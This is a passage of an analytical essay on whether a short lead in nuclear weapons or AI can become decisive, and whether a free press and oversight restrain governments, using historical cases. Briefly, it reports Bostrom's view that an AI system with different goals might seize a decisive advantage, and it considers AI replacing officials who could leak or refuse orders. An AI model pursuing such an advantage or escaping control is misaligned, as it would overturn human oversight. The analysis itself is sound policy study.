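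In June 1948 the Soviets cut the land routes to the Western-held parts of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these planes could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies kept the city going, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may well have been one reason why Soviet fighters didn't shoot down the transport planes, and why the Soviet army didn't march further west at a time when most American soldiers had gone home. Deterrence is hard to prove, because the evidence for it is an attack that didn't happen. The lead seems to have helped the United States defend the areas it already held, but it did not help to push the Soviets out of theirs.

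Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Their reasoning, as the political scientist George Quester describes it in *Nuclear monopoly*, was that a war with crude atomic bombs in the 1940s might prevent a later one in which both sides used hydrogen bombs. According to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, Quester's advocates of preventive war include Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report. Quester starts with the philosopher Bertrand Russell because Russell came from the left. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb and, according to Blackwell, was ready to carry out the threat. He wanted to prevent a nuclear war between two armed sides, and he hoped for a world government afterwards.

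Quester argues that the United States never started a preventive war because a liberal democracy could not begin a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The country had burned Tokyo and bombed Hiroshima, but in a war that was already under way. Quester also doubts that a preventive war would have solved the problem permanently, since the defeated country could have rebuilt and others could have built bombs later. There were practical reasons for restraint too, including the shortage of bombs and the danger to Western Europe. Because the moral and practical reasons both favoured restraint, we can't tell from this case which were decisive, or whether Americans would have held back if a quick, easy victory had been possible.

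Bostrom gives a further reason not to generalise from American restraint. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he thinks many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an AI system. For instance, people are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI system with different goals might not be. This matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because people, whether cautious or reckless, still make the decisions in a government that uses obedient AI.

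### How the monopoly ended

Groves told officials in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. He had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore and believed the Soviets had little of their own, but they found enough in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Chicago scientists' estimate of three or four years was very close. They had considered what Soviet physicists already knew, while Groves gave a lot of weight to secrecy and raw materials and had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

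Even just before the Soviet test, American intelligence agencies were no better than Groves at predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the most likely date was the middle of 1953. It repeated that date in a report of 20 September, three weeks after the test, while other officials were still analysing radioactive dust that an American aircraft had collected over the Pacific. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's explanation that nobody had authority over all intelligence on the Soviet project, as Groves had for the German bomb project during the war. Groves's officers had correctly concluded that the German project was far behind.

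Spies also shortened the monopoly. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and told him how fast American plants were making bomb material. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the Soviet project, insisted on copying the American design because it was known to work. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any espionage, so the spies saved it two to three years. The Soviet Union tested its own design in 1951, lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful, which supports this estimate. Perfect secrecy would have stretched a lead of four years to perhaps six or seven, still far short of 20.

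The lead shrank in the next generation of weapons. The United States set off its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months later. They needed another two years to test a two-stage bomb like the American one, so the lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet bomb one counts. In 1961 the United States still had many times as many weapons as the Soviet Union (22,229, according to the Department of Energy), but American presidents could not treat the Soviet Union as they could have treated a country without a bomb.

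### Spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies work differently from nuclear weapons, and that people who focus on who leads at the frontier are tracking the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technological revolution favors the country that spreads a broadly useful technology through the most ordinary industries. The more familiar account is that a country dominates a new industry early, collects most of the profits and uses them to overtake its rivals. Spreading a technology takes decades, and in Ding's account it depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on a large supply of competent engineers who can adapt the technology to a factory, a railway or an office.

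Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany had the more impressive laboratories and dominated the world market in synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the world's strongest economy. It didn't, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely. He similarly attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution to the gradual spread of machinery through many trades.

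Industry can take decades to adopt a new technology, as it did with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first large power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They reached about half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the need to redesign factories. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one big motor, but gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work.

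If AI follows this pattern, a lead of half a year at the frontier hardly matters, since the adoption that counts will take 10 or 20 years. Segal notes that many middle powers are hoping for this. It is less clear which of the two leading countries would benefit. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, but its factories install more robots than the rest of the world combined, and developers everywhere build on its free models.

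Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a related view that concedes more to the other side. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, and they think institutions need serious reform. On this view, a country with weaker models but better hospitals, courts and ministries could get more out of AI than the country with the best model. They announced this position alongside a new research organisation devoted to it, so they too have an interest in promoting their view.

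These are good reasons to doubt that a short lead in AI would make a country much richer than its rivals, but weaker reasons to doubt that the lead could be dangerous. The atomic bomb changed the war without spreading through the American economy, because a few secret sites and a handful of aircraft were enough. An AI system that finds security holes better than anyone else could be similar, since one agency can use it against thousands of targets without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Ding also has only three cases, and in each of them people did the adopting. If AI systems can do much of the engineering needed to adapt a technology to each industry, AI might spread faster than electricity did, though laws, habits and construction times would still slow it.

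### When AI speeds up AI research

People who think a short lead could become decisive mostly rely on recursive self-improvement. To vary the doubling example, suppose that as AI takes over the research, the time each doubling of capability takes keeps halving, from 12 months to six, then three, and so on. A follower goes through the same steps six months later. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower after a year, twice as capable after 18 months, and nearly five times as capable after 22 and a half months, although it is still only six months ahead. This pace can't be sustained, since it would require infinitely many doublings within two years, but a few such steps would be enough to matter.

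The main objection is that research has parts AI can't speed up. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, if AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets only about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster. Anthropic has already met this problem. By May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but then people could not review it fast enough. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

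Its other data show where AI is strong and where people are still better. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The best Claude model achieved a speedup of about three times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. That test sets the goal in advance, and the ability to choose what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done instead. A judge, itself a Claude model that could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

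The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

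The factor of two is uncertain. It rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the statistical margin as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers.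 Outsiders can therefore check only part of the conclusion. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public when METR published it.

Some forecasters changed their minds because of the assessment anyway. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, which they urge companies to do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see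 the redacted evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues are not convinced that such measurements capture research as a whole. Most of the measurements use tasks whose results are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. These results are consistent with AI speeding up research while still being well short of doing all of it.

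The balance between countries depends on whether rivals speed up as well. Suppose American companies progress at twice the old rate and Chinese companies stay at the old rate. A lead of six months would then grow to 18 months within a year, the kind of gap Anthropic hopes for by 2028. But if the Chinese companies also double their pace after six months, by using AI systems about as good as the ones that sped up the Americans, the lead at the end of the year would be six months again. The gap in capability would be twice as large as at the start, but the Chinese companies would cover that distance twice as fast. METR's study covers only one American company, so it can't show which of these is happening. In public models, at least, the Chinese lag in October 2026 was still close to its average since 2023.

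## Have public scrutiny and a free press restrained governments with dangerous technology?

Drexler and Amodei both rely on voters, courts and reporters to keep a powerful democracy from abusing its lead. This works only if someone leaks or investigates a secret and a publisher prints it. Leaders must then suffer politically and change the policy, and officials who remember the scandal must hesitate before committing another abuse.

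Public scrutiny restrains a government only through a series of steps, each of which can fail. The public learns of a secret programme only if an insider who knows enough will risk prison or the programme does damage that outsiders can see. An editor must believe the source, and the government must be unable to stop publication. Even then, the story hurts leaders politically only if rivals can use it and voters object to what it describes. Baum and Potter, in *War and Democratic Constraint*, argue that citizens can hold leaders to account over foreign policy only where a strong opposition blows the whistle and robust media pass the warning on to the public. Changing the policy also requires an institution with authority over the programme and some way to check that officials obey.

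Deterrence also depends on timing. Suppose an official gains G from an abuse and would lose C if the public learned of it while the official was still in office. A purely self-interested official holds back only if p × C is greater than G, where p is the chance of exposure before the official leaves office. If a secret is certain to come out, but only after 20 years, p is close to zero.

### Famines and newspapers

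The best-known evidence that a free press saves lives concerns famine. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, writes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943. Sen says famines stopped when the country became a democracy, although it remained poor and prone to drought. In China's famine of 1958 to 1961, nearly 30 million people died while the government kept its disastrous policies in place for three years, with no opposition party or newspaper able to challenge them. A government can usually prevent famine by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food, and Sen thinks one that faces elections has little choice but to do so.

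Critics have looked for exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenges Sen with the case of Bihar, an Indian state whose government declared a famine in 1967. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) considers Zimbabwe, where the government harassed journalists but newspapers would still have reported a famine and voters could still defeat the ruling party. Sen's defenders can reclassify some awkward cases by appealing to the words "substantial" and "relatively free" in his rule. His rule also rests on comparisons between whole countries, which differ in many ways besides their newspapers.

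Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, got round part of this problem by comparing 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. All had elections and a fairly free press, but newspaper circulation varied a lot. In simplified form, they estimated

g = α + β + δs + φz + γ(s × z)

where g is the relief a state government provides in a year, s is the size of the shock (a fall in food production, or flood damage to crops) and z is newspaper circulation. The terms α and β absorb whatever is permanently different about a state, or common to all states in one year. The important number is γ, which measures whether governments respond more strongly to the same shock where people buy more newspapers.

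Indian states with higher newspaper circulation increased public food distribution more when food production fell. A 10 percent fall in production was associated with a 1 percent rise in distribution in a state with median circulation, and a 2.28 percent rise in a state at the 75th percentile. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the whole effect, while those in English and Hindi made no measurable difference. This is evidence against education or wealth explaining both newspaper circulation and relief, because educated and wealthy people presumably buy English papers too. State governments also distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them, which suggests that they were thinking of votes.

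Besley and Burgess explain the result with a model in which politicians are altruists who always help, selfish people who never help, or opportunists who help if it improves their chances of re-election. Newspapers can change only the opportunists' behaviour, and even opportunists make no effort if they are certain to win or lose. So the press works through political competition, and does little to restrain a leader who no longer needs votes.

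Famine is a favourable case for the press, and Sen calls it "in many ways, the easiest case to analyze". A government can't hide hunger from the people suffering it, who can vote, and few people gain from a famine. The victims of a secret weapon, by contrast, may not know what happened to them or may live abroad, and many officials and contractors may want to keep the weapon.

### Oversight of what voters can't see

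Michael Colaresi, an American political scientist, argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that democracies can keep secrets without losing control of them if someone outside the executive can open the files later. He calls this retrospective oversight, which includes freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with the power to investigate, and legal protection for the press. Citizens who expect to eventually see the records have more reason to trust leaders who ask for secrecy now.

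In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) tested part of this argument on international disputes, using a Bradley-Terry model, which bases each country's chance of winning on its ability relative to its opponent's. Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight of national security were more likely to win disputes than democracies without it, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies.

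This is useful evidence against the idea that oversight badly weakens a democracy in a contest with a dictatorship. But winning disputes and killing more enemy soldiers are signs of effectiveness, and an effective government can still abuse its power. Countries with strong oversight may also differ in other ways that help them win. *Democracy, Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis*, a later research note, points out that Colaresi had not shown that such countries are better at keeping secrets during a crisis. Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, adds that oversight committees rarely look at foreign policy and mostly deal with surveillance of their own countries' citizens.

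In *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (Good Authority, 2014), Tobias Gibson says he would rather have Congress examine secret policies as they happen. He doubts that adding overseers would help, because oversight takes effort and each body may leave it to the others.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar is more pessimistic about official oversight, because judges and legislators depend on the executive for their facts and can't easily discover what it has decided to hide. According to Manosevitz's review of the book in a CIA journal, Sagar thinks Congress investigates well once someone has revealed an abuse, but seldom finds one itself. A few members receive secret briefings but may not lawfully disclose what they hear. In a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the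 National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, and Wyden, who knew this was false, could not say so.

Courts also have difficulty checking a government's claim that information must stay secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), widows of men who had died in a bomber crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The report, which became public about half a century later, described poor maintenance of the aircraft and revealed little or nothing about secret equipment.

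Sagar therefore sees leaks as the main safeguard, though he calls this conclusion "bitter medicine". According to *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood's (2014) review for the website Lawfare, Sagar would excuse leakers who reveal an abuse of public authority, have clear evidence of it, do not threaten public safety disproportionately, and disclose no more than necessary. They should normally act openly, but may stay anonymous when revealing gross wrongdoing. Manosevitz stresses the objection that nobody elected leakers or the reporters who print their material. They may misjudge the danger, or leak for reasons of their own.

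Aftergood, who ran a project against excessive secrecy, thinks Sagar gives up on official channels too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch fully overturned agencies' decisions to keep documents secret in 27 percent of its cases and partly overturned them in another 41 percent. That is a surprisingly high rate for officials judging other officials. But someone has to know or guess that a document exists before asking for it, so the panel does little about programmes nobody outside has heard of.

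### Two germ weapons programmes

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943, and for 25 years the public knew very little about them. Army scientists sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 to see how a germ attack would spread, and in 1966 they dropped light bulbs full of bacteria in the New York subway. Americans found out about these experiments in the late 1970s.

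The scandal that drew attention to the programme began on 13 March 1968, when a jet sprayed 320 gallons of the chemical nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. Its tanks malfunctioned and released some of the agent too high, and the wind carried it to Skull Valley, 27 miles away. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) puts the toll at about 6,400 dead sheep, plus 600 too sick to save. Dugway officials denied any recent tests. On 21 March Frank Moss, a Utah senator, released a Pentagon document that described the spraying. The Pentagon had let the document out by mistake, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024), and ranchers said the false denials had kept them from treating their animals.

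Exposure took eight days, but the political reaction took about a year. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*, Utah officials seemed reluctant to investigate because the military was the state's largest employer and might move its base. In February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw an NBC documentary about the sheep. In April a *New York Times* editorial, quoted in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, urged Congress to take down the "Please Do Not Disturb" sign. McCarthy's hearings began in May and revealed that the military had been disposing of old chemical weapons by sinking ships loaded with them. In July a leaking nerve-agent weapon injured 24 people at an American base on Okinawa.

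On 30 April, between the editorial and the hearings, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review. He was worried about the programmes, the policy and "our public posture", according to a note to Kissinger (1969) in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. The resulting review was the first major one in more than 15 years. On 25 November President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

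Declassified papers suggest that public criticism played a large role in President Nixon's decision to end the US biological warfare programs. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of these papers, describes an administration that felt an urgent need to answer critics, whom the Vietnam War had made angrier. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted the decision widely publicized to overcome public cynicism. Nixon had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have done it.

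But public criticism can't explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept nerve agents. The sheep, the leak on Okinawa and the sunken ships were all scandals about chemical weapons. Yet Nixon promised only that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, and the country did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023. Biological weapons were easier to give up. They act slowly and unpredictably and might infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so a country with a costly nuclear arsenal had reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had sent Kissinger, a former colleague, studies arguing that the weapons were dangerous and of little use.

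Not everyone in the programme agreed that the weapons were useless. Jonathan Tucker notes in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the work just when it had succeeded after 25 years of effort. Public scrutiny probably prompted the government's 1969 review, but the weapons' low military value explains most of what the government decided. It might have kept a weapon that generals considered essential, even after the same hearings.

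Not everyone obeyed Nixon's order. The CIA kept a small stock of toxins, including about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people. Richard Helms, its director at the time, testified that he had ordered the stock's destruction. Senate investigators made the matter public in 1975, five years after the order.

The Soviet Union signed the same treaty in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people downwind and sheep in villages up to 50 kilometres away.

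Up to that point the accident resembles Dugway, where wind also carried a weapon out of a military site and local people saw the damage. But Sverdlovsk had no independent newspaper to report it and no opposition senator to release a document. KGB officers took the hospital records, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes for more than a decade. Émigré and West German publications reported an accident within a year, but the Soviet government denied the reports, and in the 1980s Meselson found the meat story plausible. In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, said that military work had caused the outbreak. Two years later a team led by Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release.

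Yeltsin also admitted that the Soviet programme had run throughout the Cold War, as New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts. Western governments had learned much of this from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and had complained privately to Moscow. Reporters and voters in democracies could do very little about a secret programme in a country without a free press.

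The United States and the Soviet Union differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't prove the press made the difference. Still, doctors and officials in both countries knew enough to contradict the official story, and only the Americans could get what they knew published. The comparison also suggests a drawback of relying on scrutiny. By giving up its programme, the United States gave the Soviet Union the lead in biological weapons for two decades. American nuclear weapons probably kept that from mattering much, but a country might not have a substitute for the next technology it gives up. The renunciation also failed to convince the Soviet Union. Wampler thinks revelations such as the CIA's hidden stock probably encouraged the Soviet programme, because Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had never stopped.

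### Plutonium, telegrams and telephones

Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the American atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without their informed consent, to learn how the body gets rid of it. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The fear of exposure mainly produced more secrecy. The commission also wrote rules on consent that year, though many researchers never heard of them.

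A newsletter reported the plutonium injections in 1976, and a congressional subcommittee published a report on 31 radiation experiments in 1986, but neither had much effect. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the names and stories of several of the patients. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, began opening the files the next month. President Bill Clinton appointed a committee, which found that the government had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, many of them harmless uses of radioactive tracers. Clinton apologised in October 1995. Aftergood counts O'Leary as evidence against Sagar's claim that officials have no incentive to reveal their predecessors' wrongdoing. But she had an unusually good opportunity, because the Cold War was over and most of the people responsible had retired or died.

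The most thorough American investigation of secret government power began with a newspaper story. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War in the United States. A month later the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church. Its investigators found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, and that since 1945 the NSA and its predecessors had been getting copies of international telegrams from three American companies. They also found that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King, and had sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself. Burglars had exposed part of the FBI's campaign against activists in 1971 by stealing files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailing them to newspapers.

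These revelations led to lasting reforms. Congress created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a warrant from a special court for most intelligence wiretaps on people in the United States. The law appears to have restrained wiretapping for more than two decades, though nobody outside government can be sure. But in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Officials who knew the law and remembered the scandal still carried out the programme because they feared another attack more than exposure.

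James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of *The New York Times* had a story about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme before the presidential election of November 2004. The White House told their editors that publication would help terrorists, and the paper held the story for more than a year. It published the story on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the information in a book. By then President Bush had won a second term and could not run again. In 2007 the administration put the programme under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 2008 Congress changed the law at least as much to accommodate the programme as to restrain it, authorising much of the surveillance with more supervision than before and protecting the telephone companies that had helped from lawsuits.

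The NSA was also collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. *USA Today* reported this in 2006, but the government refused to confirm it and the collection continued. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters a secret court order that proved it. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most of Sagar's conditions, though he criticises Snowden for fleeing prosecution and notes that the disclosures went well beyond the phone records. Good Authority quotes Clapper as later saying that the agencies would have avoided the problem if they had told the public about the programme from the start. He may have been right, since many Americans would have accepted it in 2001.

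### Whether the public would object

Exposure restrains a government only if people dislike what they learn. The victims in most of these American scandals were Americans, and some of the angriest people were ranchers, patients' families and members of Congress. But much of the harm a technological leader could do would fall on foreigners, who can't vote in its elections. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

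*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether Americans still had so few objections to using nuclear weapons. A representative sample read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The American military could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, with similar civilian deaths predicted from each. The nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success, while different groups read that the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance. When both were equally likely to work, about one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. When asked to suppose that the president had already used nuclear weapons, nearly half approved even if conventional weapons would have worked just as well. Most people seemed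 to judge the strike by its results, and few treated nuclear weapons as forbidden.

The scenario in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) was closer to the 1945 decision. In it, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States has invaded, and its army is stuck. The president can continue towards Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

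| Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 million | 48% | 60% |

Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold reduced preference for the strike by only about eight percentage points and did not reduce approval.

Later researchers have found more resistance. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), repeated a version of the Iran experiment in which the Americans would bomb the city with conventional weapons. They varied the questions to bring in law and ethics, and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose such a bombing in real life. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found that support for nuclear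 use fell when people read vivid descriptions of what the weapons do. Reporters could publish such descriptions, but to influence the decision they would usually have to do so before the attack, when the government controls most of the information.

*What Do Americans Really Think about Conflict with Nuclear North Korea?* (2019), by Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, found that most people surveyed did not want a preventive strike. Roughly a third were willing to support one, and that share hardly changed when the expected deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. These answers partly support Quester's view that a democracy would not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood, but they give little reassurance about its restraint once a war has begun.

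People answering a survey risk nothing and have a few minutes to think, so the percentages are poor predictions of how they would behave in a crisis. Still, the results suggest that a president who used a terrible weapon to save American soldiers might not suffer politically. Presidents since 1945 have refrained, even when losing wars, so something other than voters' likely anger must have helped restrain them. Fear of retaliation, allies' opinions and leaders' own consciences are all plausible explanations.

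### How long exposure took

| Secret | Start | Public exposure | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VX test at Dugway | March 1968 | March 1968 | 8 days | New limits on open-air tests, and pressure for Nixon's review |
| NSA wiretaps without warrants | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | Court supervision, then a law permitting much of it |
| CIA's forbidden toxins | February 1970 | 1975 | 5 years | The CIA gave up the stock |
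| NSA's bulk phone records | October 2001 | June 2013, with documents | 12 years | Congress ended bulk collection |
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | April 1979 | May 1992 | 13 years | Pensions for victims' families |
| FBI campaign against activists | 1956 | 1971 | 15 years | The FBI closed the programme within weeks |
| Soviet germ weapons after the treaty | 1972 | 1992 | 20 years | Yeltsin ordered the programme closed |
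| Mock germ attacks on American cities | 1950 | 1976 | 26 years | Little, since the Army had already stopped |
| Copying of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 years | The NSA stopped, and Congress passed the 1978 law |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1976, with names in 1993 | 31 to 48 years | An apology and compensation |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, and the true delays are probably longer than the table suggests because it can't include anything still secret. Exposure was also often partial. The Army never accepted blame for the sheep deaths. Axios reports that the Army itself had found "incontrovertible" evidence that VX killed the animals, but the public learned of this only when the *Salt Lake Tribune* obtained the finding some 30 years after the deaths.

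The Dugway test became public quickly because thousands of dead animals lay in the open on private land in a country with a free press. Wiretaps and copied telegrams leave nothing for a neighbour to find, so they stayed secret until an insider, a burglar or an investigator with the power to demand files exposed them. The number of people who know a secret also matters, but less than one might expect, since Biopreparat stayed secret even though tens of thousands of people worked for it. Publication does not lead to reform at once either, as the plutonium story was in print for 17 years before it caused a scandal.

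In the longest cases, exposure came too late to stop the abuse or punish the people who had ordered it, though it helped produce laws and apologies. A technological lead can end before such secrets come out. The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, and only one secret in the table, the Dugway test, became public in less time. The wiretapping took 50 months to become public, and *The New York Times* had the story for more than a year of that time.

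## Would those checks hold over whoever leads in AI?

Edward Snowden could expose the NSA's collection of phone records because the agency needed people like him to run its computers. If AI systems took over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, fewer people could leak a government's secrets. Fewer could also refuse its orders, which was the danger that Drexler and Anthropic stressed.

Officials and workers in Germany stopped a coup in March 1920 by refusing to cooperate. Right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed a politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor, and the regular army would not fire on them. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up within a week. He would have had a better chance if machines that obeyed his orders had run the ministries,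 the bank and the power stations.

A smaller staff also means fewer leaks. The physicist David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), estimated that each person who knows a large secret has roughly a four-in-a-million chance of exposing it in any one year. If N people know the secret and p is that yearly chance, the chance that it comes out within t years is about

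1 − e^(−Npt)

The chance that a secret gets out within six years is about even if 30,000 people know it and below 1 percent if 300 do. These figures are unreliable, because Grimes derived p from only three cases, all of them secrets that came out, and tens of thousands of people at Biopreparat kept theirs for years. But whatever p is, a secret should be less likely to get out when fewer people know it.

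Copies of one model also lack the independence that Drexler thought checks and balances need. Suppose each of 100 officials has a 3 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one refuses, and perhaps warns the public, is 95 percent. A hundred copies of the same model would probably all obey or all refuse. AI could therefore be the better check if its developers had trained it to refuse illegal orders and nobody had secretly changed the training.

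### How a small group could seize power

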